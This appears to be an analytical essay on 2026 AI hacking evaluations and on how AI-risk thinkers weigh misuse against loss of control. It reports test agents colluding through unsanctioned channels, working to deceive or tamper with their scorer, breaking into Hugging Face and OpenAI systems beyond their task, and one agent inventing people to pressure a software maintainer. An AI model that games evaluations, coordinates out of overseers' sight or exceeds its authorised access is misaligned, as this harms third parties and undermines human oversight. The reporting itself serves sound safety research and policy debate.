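In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

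These targets were easy because they had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. But the model's performance was still improving at the largest computing budget AISI allowed, so the scores probably understated its ability.

AISI also estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which means tasks become almost six times as long in a year rather than about 2.8 times. Newer models, including Mythos Preview, then exceeded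 the faster trend.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months preparing a harder range called Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not plant a way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find its own route.

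On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it completed, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the cyber range "to hold for a lot longer".

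GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do that only about 5 percent of the time, so Astra's true rate in these conditions is probably higher than 78 percent. The models also formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

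The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results do not apply to the versions the public can use.
- Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI system was responding to its alerts.
- A mistake in setting up the network let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.
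- The network was small, had no real users and lacked some recent security updates.

The setup error matters most because it let the models skip a stage of the attack, so the test cannshow that they would have got in from outside. The test is better evidence of how quickly models were improving, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It noted that human guidance or a larger budget might have improved the results further.

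### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), has a "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A model reaches it if it can find "zero-days", flaws unknown to a program's makers, and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

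Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out this level. By 2 September it said the model had reached it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November, and AISI said its December results supported the rating for both models. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second part of the definition, since the models had only a goal and no planted route, but it was a simulation rather than a real critical system.

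Anthropic had spent more than nine months in Karnofsky's "grey zone" on biology, while OpenAI left the equivalent position on cybersecurity within weeks. Despite the clearer result, OpenAI did not pause. It strengthened its safeguards and launched GPT-6.2 Astra with the "Critical" rating. An if-then commitment permits this if the safeguards are good enough. But safeguards that block customers' harmful requests do little about a model that causes trouble inside the company before launch.

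### The break-in at Hugging Face

That had already happened in July, when OpenAI was running a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of models that work through long tasks by themselves. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company had never intended to release. Astra was not involved.

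OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the testing organisation that grew out of Christiano's research centre, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and reported on 26 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

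The test included some unsolvable tasks by mistake, and agents that received them started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the hacking. However, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers too, so they worked together on ways to deceive or tamper with it. One agent coordinated much of this effort and assigned jobs to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

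The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the agents as trying to steal solutions. Investigators who read the agents' written reasoning found a different main motive. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a short summary that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

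As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat. The simple cheat would have worked, and the test would have recorded it as successful hacking.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They looked only at events up to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The researchers said that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

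OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents in a separate test then found access keys the first group had left behind and used them to gain control of some of OpenAI's own computers. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says this later activity set off OpenAI's first alarm, on 19 July. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, with the help of an AI system that looks for unusual activity, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

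### A misuse test that found something else

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company instead of the practice software OpenAI wanted them to attack. Misuse evaluations address the risk from malicious people, but no malicious person was involved in this incident. The same skills that raised concern about criminals using the agents also allowed the agents to do something their developer did not want.

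This was misalignment, but only a partial loss of control. OpenAI could not stop the behaviour because it had not noticed it, but Hugging Face locked the agents out, and the attack did no major damage. The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score and showed no sign of a wider plan to take power.

AISI had a similar surprise on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network that people use to hide their identity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real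 harm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped. AISI was unsure whether they understood that their targets were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made it look as if the agents could complete the task only by going out of bounds. But agents also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI concluded that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority inside a research organisation, as well as from people who deliberately misuse a public model.

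Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the idea that machines went rogue at Hugging Face. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and argues that talk of autonomous models suits the company because it excuses the failure and makes its products seem powerful. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, and both organisations had given agents tasks with serious mistakes in them. But poor engineering only explains how the agents could reach real targets, not why hundreds of them tried after writing that the attack was no part of their job. Anyone who fears loss of control would also expect companies to make ordinary mistakes, and would want models that stay within their instructions when that happens.

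### Christiano's warning and the earlier arguments

Cotra, who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy before joining METR, gave a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence. Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

Christiano spoke in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Forbes Australia quoted him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He did not put a number on "high". An earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, dates from when he was encouraging companies to adopt RSPs. It described his timelines for very advanced AI as relatively modest, with a 15 percent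 chance of it arriving by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Forecasts of AI's arrival and of a takeover are not directly comparable, but the two statements suggest that he had come to expect the danger much sooner.

The July agents illustrate the mechanism Christiano feared. They put enormous effort into the score and very little into the skill it was supposed to measure. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem was not limited to one company's prototype. Such cheating can make a model look better at a particular task than it is, which is the reverse of sandbagging. However, breaking the rules of a hacking test may itself take considerable skill.

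Yudkowsky had described a similar failure twenty years earlier in his smiling faces example. He and Bostrom expected such a system to behave well while it was weak. But the July agents misbehaved long before they could have resisted being switched off, and left tens of thousands of messages about it. Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, even when they were trying to fool the scorer. The incident is therefore strong evidence that models will cheat for a score, but weak evidence about whether a more strategic system would hide its intentions.

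In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI came closer to anticipating what happened. They warned of harm from models in internal use and asked companies to monitor for it continuously. Russell had wanted a kill switch for systems that break into other computers. OpenAI could presumably have ended its test at any time, but a kill switch is of little use if the operator doesn't know it is needed, and OpenAI's alarm came six days after Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion.

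### Early warning or lucky accident?

Supporters of testing had hoped that dangerous behaviour would appear under controlled conditions while there was still time to respond. That was part of Christiano's case for RSPs in 2023, and the events of July partly support it. Cyber tests put capable models under pressure, the testers kept records that investigators could read afterwards, and the harm was small. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of discovering the problem and argued that this was the kind of behaviour it exists to find.

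The tests also led to improvements in testing. AISI began building monitors that can block an agent during a test, and it tightened its control over internet access. METR called on companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including how the agents' apparent motives arose in training. In September AISI published a test designed to measure unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

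The tests themselves did not reveal these incidents. ExploitGym scored agents on whether they had broken into practice software, so no score would have revealed an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security system caught the intruders, and OpenAI learned of the attack only because other agents later broke into its computers. AISI also made its discovery through general network security, since it had no monitor on the test itself. The institute admitted that it had not foreseen how far the agents would go. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in training in May, two months before the attack.

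The tests may also have helped cause the behaviour. Testers removed safeguards, set very hard or impossible tasks and rewarded success. These conditions help show what a model can do, but they may make misbehaviour look more common than it would be in ordinary use. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was outside the tests.

The sceptical account is more accurate about how people found out. The warning depended on mistakes in the tests, an alert victim and agents that made little attempt to hide from people. MIRI's objection to relying on capability tests still holds, because a model that concealed its activity better might have left nothing for a security team to notice. But the incidents weaken the view that loss of control can give no useful warning. MIRI had acknowledged in 2024 that people might demonstrate some weaker abilities in time. The July incidents were such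 a demonstration, involving real models in real organisations.

After the warning, OpenAI published a detailed account and let in outside investigators, though Platformer pointed out that nothing had required it to release so much detail. In September, AISI found with its new test that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in less than half the time GPT-6 Astra had needed.

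## Whether these thinkers changed which risk they put first

Most of the early AI-risk thinkers supported tests for dangerous capabilities after 2023, mainly in biological weapons and hacking. They may have come to think misuse was the greater danger, but they may also have had other reasons, because a person can put a risk first in several senses.

People might put one risk ahead of another because it is more likely, would do more harm, is easier to measure, or is more persuasive to lawmakers. A billion-dollar cyberattack, for example, is much more likely than human extinction but much less harmful. Someone who thinks loss of control is both more likely and worse than misuse can still support misuse tests, because they give clearer results and legislators accept them more readily.

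Support for the tests is therefore weak evidence that a thinker changed their mind. Suppose that 10 percent of these thinkers had moved misuse to the top of their list, and that 95 percent of that group supported misuse tests, compared with 80 percent of the rest. Learning that one of them supported the tests would raise the chance that they had changed their mind from 10 percent to just under 12 percent. Their statements about the likelihood and severity of each risk are better evidence.

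### MIRI's order of dangers

In *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's case written no earlier than September 2024, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) gave a guess of above 90% for Yudkowsky's own figure. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since MIRI's depends on what governments do, but they give no sign that its leaders had become less worried.

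MIRI's argument also explains why it ranks misuse low. An ordinary weapon helps its owner, so it matters who owns it. MIRI thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at everything, would serve nobody and would kill everyone, whether a company or an army built it and whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about any superintelligence built with something like current methods and understanding.

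MIRI's governance team gave misuse more space. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) lists four sources of catastrophe: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and "lock-in", such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. It calls loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Its definition of misuse is unusually broad because it includes disasters that careless people cause by accident.

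They then rate each danger in four possible futures.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build advanced AI itself | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

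Misuse is rated a high risk in only one of the four futures, the one most like the present. A government project could prevent much of the misuse by keeping its models away from terrorists, but it could still build a system that nobody could control. Only a halt makes loss of control unlikely on these ratings.

### How bad is "misuse"?

One reader of the agenda objected that "misuse" could mean anything from a billion-dollar cyberattack to ten million deaths to the end of humanity. "War" covers a similar range. Policymakers may have to accept more of one danger to reduce another, and they can't do that sensibly if the same label covers both recoverable and unrecoverable losses.

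Another commenter agreed that the agenda mixed the two, and suggested that people who care most about the distant future should rank loss of control as the worst, followed by lock-in, then misuse and war. The commenter doubted that decision-makers were close to having to make such trade-offs, so was content to keep grouping the dangers together.

The objection is sound. If misuse and loss of control are both rated "high" risks, readers can't tell much about which is worse, or even which is likelier, unless both ratings refer to the same amount of harm. A survey described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) did specify an amount: more than a million deaths or over $100 billion of damage. The 272 researchers surveyed estimated the chance of a catastrophe that large by 2030, even with efforts to prevent it, at 12 percent each for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm and for AI's own dangerous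 capabilities. The two risks could still differ in how likely they are to cause extinction.

The difference matters a great deal to anyone who multiplies probability by harm. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, makes this point. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, while a 10 percent chance of an attack that killed ten million people amounts to one million. The attack is ten times likelier, but the extinction risk carries 80 times as many expected deaths, even without counting people who would otherwise have lived later. The comparison depends on accepting the 1 percent estimate, which sceptics would put far lower.

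MIRI's governance team soon became more explicit about how severe it considered each risk. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at MIRI, wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) that large cyberattacks, new biological weapons, war and AI-assisted oppression could cause unprecedented catastrophes, but that "humanity can probably survive them". They saw a greater and less reversible danger in AI systems permanently taking power from people.

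They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

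Scher and colleagues say that fear of misalignment is their main reason for wanting a halt. They add that a halt would also reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so people who don't share that fear might still support it. *The Problem* makes a similar case for MIRI's proposed "off switch", which MIRI hopes will attract wider support than a ban because it would also help with smaller emergencies, such as a flood of automated misinformation during an epidemic. MIRI had begun citing misuse to persuade other people, but it still put loss of control first.

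### Christiano's probabilities

Christiano published detailed estimates in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 and before biology dominated the discussion in Washington. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them. Together they imply a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

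| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by people take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
| Most humans die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

He puts takeover first, at 22 percent, in line with what he had written a year earlier. His 9 percent for other deaths includes wars between states as well as terrorism.

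The gap narrows if one counts only futures in which most people die within the ten years. Christiano gave those a 20 percent chance, with 11 percent from takeover and 9 percent from everything else. He thought an AI takeover might well leave many people alive. Misuse may also account for part of the table's last row, because some permanent dystopias would be created by people who used AI to seize power. If everything in the last two rows counted as misuse, misuse would reach 24 percent and exceed AI takeover. But those rows also include unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy, so the true share is lower.

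Christiano warned readers to treat the numbers as having only half a significant figure, and said he might give 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 percent for systems built by people had much to do with his job. His answers also depended on the question. Fortune (2023) reported that he had told the Bankless podcast there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of a takeover that killed many or most people, and perhaps a 50 percent chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level.

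One reader thought disaster was at least 95 percent likely without effective intervention. Christiano replied that if nobody tried to prevent a takeover by AI systems built by people, the chance of one was about 50 percent. His actual estimate was 15 percent, so he assumed that ordinary efforts would remove more than two thirds of the danger. MIRI expected no such reduction. Christiano and MIRI both put takeover ahead of terrorism, but this difference helps explain why he was willing to work on company policies and government tests.

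In November 2026 he was still warning about takeover, and he now called the risk over the next three years high. This warning doesn't show exactly how he compared takeover with other dangers, but it gives no reason to think he had come to rank misuse above it.

### Karnofsky and concentrated power

Karnofsky's public work in 2023 was mainly about AI systems taking power. In a long interview that July, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he discussed how AIs might do so even if they were no smarter than people. He also discussed how AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could be catastrophic.

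By July 2025 he had given this second possibility equal weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that he cared most about concentration of power, where "either AIs or malicious humans" had more power than the rest of the world combined. A dictator with an army of obedient AI systems is misusing them, so part of what Karnofsky feared most was a form of misuse. Uplift trials on beginners in a laboratory, however, would provide no evidence about it.

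He called AI-assisted bioweapons "pretty high-ranking" on his list. He and his collaborators tried to judge each threat by whether it extended something that had already happened. Bioweapons had essentially never caused a catastrophe, but natural pandemics had killed enormous numbers of people, and he thought a deliberate one would be unusually hard to defend against. He also pointed out that an AI might release a pathogen itself. Stockpiles of good masks would help whether a person or an AI released it.

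As in 2024, Karnofsky found cyberattacks the least convincing of the main categories. Cyberattacks on power grids and water plants had usually caused shutdowns that staff reversed within hours, and people with guns had damaged such places more than hackers had. The 2026 tests later showed that models had become far better at hacking. But he mainly doubted how much damage hacking does, and the attack on Hugging Face did little damage.

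He also described a patient version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a power-seeking AI is helpful and honest for so long that people put it in charge of more and more, until it no longer needs their permission. In his account, no test of behaviour would detect this, so the danger he ranked highest could also be the hardest to measure.

Karnofsky's work at Anthropic covered both human misuse and misaligned models. In October 2025 he co-authored *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether the company's models might sabotage its work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues observed that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had so far come into force mainly because of human misuse. They judged the risk from misaligned models very low but not fully negligible, and described the report as practice for obligations that might come later.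 Four months later Karnofsky wrote that helping novices make weapons was outside the "maximal-stakes category".

Karnofsky's emphasis changed. In 2016 he said that misuse should not dominate people's thinking about AI. In 2025 he said his greatest concern involved both malicious humans and AI systems, but he still did not rank the bioweapon threat first.

### Ord's estimates

Ord belongs to a slightly later generation of writers, but he is a useful comparison because he estimated both risks before the tests began. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so both estimates refer to the same level of severity.

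Toby Ord's estimates put the existential risk from AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics. But *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying he meant the numbers to show only "the right order of magnitude", and a factor of three is less than one order of magnitude. The categories also overlap. If a terrorist designed a virus with an AI model's help, the attack would seem to belong under pandemics, even though AI made it possible.

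Ord's estimate for pandemics is also open to challenge. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* argues that he gives too little support for it, and an earlier part of the series found that many of the estimates by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie were orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists. If the true figure for engineered pandemics were 1 in 3,000, Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI would make it 300 times as dangerous. The early thinkers' ranking would then be much easier to defend, provided that the AI estimate was better founded.

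Ord reviewed his risk estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities. But he also thought they were less like the goal-seeking agents he had feared in 2020, and they had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values. Governments had begun to act, while companies were competing harder. He called the picture mixed for both pandemics and AI, and said none of his estimates had "moved that far".

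He was less certain by November 2025. In the podcast episode *Toby Ord* (2025), he said that AI posed the greatest risk of the present decade and described four ways it might lead to disaster:

- an AI system with its own goals takes over
- a person uses AI to seize power
- AI advice helps someone create a technology that kills everyone, most obviously a bioweapon
- AI systems gradually earn more of the world's money and power until people are at their mercy

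Ord said he did not know which of the four dangers was the most dangerous, and that some remedies for one would make others worse. This was a change from *The Precipice*, where he had concentrated on an AI seizing control because he found it the most plausible existential risk from AI, though he acknowledged that experts disagreed. This was a spoken remark, and he didn't attribute the change to the results of misuse tests. In July 2026 he was calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which would address all four dangers to some extent.

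### Russell, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute

Russell put control first in his Senate testimony in July 2023, as he had in his 2019 book. *The Problem* quotes an analogy of his that explains why. No human can beat a good chess program, even one running on a laptop, and Russell asks people to imagine the world as a larger board on which machines make the better moves. The danger in this analogy does not depend on a malicious user. His support for California's SB 1047 in 2024 showed the minimum he would accept, not which risk he feared most.

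Bostrom had written at length about both loss of control over AI and the misuse of dangerous technology before the tests began, in *Superintelligence* and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Neither work can show whether events after 2023 changed which risk he put first. A later warning from him about bioterrorism would not by itself show a change either, since he had already written about that danger.

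The Future of Life Institute had also worried about misuse for years, as its 2015 letter against autonomous weapons shows. Its 2024 paper on chemical and biological weapons extended that concern to a new subject. The institute's request for rules against one danger does not show how it ranks that danger against others.

The clearest comparisons are these.

| Thinker | Earlier position | Later position | Verdict |
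|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares | Loss of control first | Extinction the default outcome; humanity can probably survive misuse (2025) | No change |
| Christiano | Takeover 22%, other mass deaths 9% (April 2023) | High risk of takeover within three years (2026) | No change |
| Karnofsky | Misuse should not dominate (2016) | Power concentrated in AIs or malicious humans; bioweapons rank high (2025) | Emphasis changed |
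| Russell | Control problem first (2019) | Control problem first (July 2023) | No change up to 2023 |
| Ord | AI takeover the most plausible existential risk from AI (2020) | Does not know which of four AI dangers is greatest (2025) | Ranking changed, to undecided |

If a thinker's only later statement was support for misuse tests, the right verdict would be "too little evidence." None of the five verdicts here rests only on such support.

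### Public statements and private beliefs

People who want to influence policy have reasons to be careful about what they say publicly. Karnofsky said in 2025 that publicly asking for a policy does not reliably make it more likely. He thought that if Anthropic had called for an AI licensing system when many safety advocates wanted one, it would have lost credibility without getting the system. A company's silence about a measure is therefore poor evidence that its staff think the measure unnecessary. He also told listeners not to trust people at AI companies, including himself, and to judge their arguments with their financial interests in mind.

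MIRI published a figure above 90 percent for the risk of extinction, which many officials would find absurd. Someone trying to persuade lawmakers would normally talk less about extinction and more about terrorists, so MIRI is unlikely to have been hiding a greater fear of misuse. Still, it has argued for two decades that AI might kill everyone, which gives it reasons not to revise that opinion in public.

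Statements that are awkward for the speaker deserve more weight. One example is Karnofsky's remark about the "maximal-stakes category", which he made while defending his employer's record. Another is Ord's admission that he could not say which AI danger was greatest. He was well known for his numerical estimates and had little to gain by admitting this.

Some thinkers may not have had a settled private ranking for a public statement to reveal. Christiano put the chance of takeover at 22 percent and the chance of most people dying from other causes at 9 percent, a wide enough gap that he would probably have kept that order on another day. But he put the chance of most people dying through takeover at 11 percent, only two points above the figure for other causes, and by his own account he might have reversed that order the next day.
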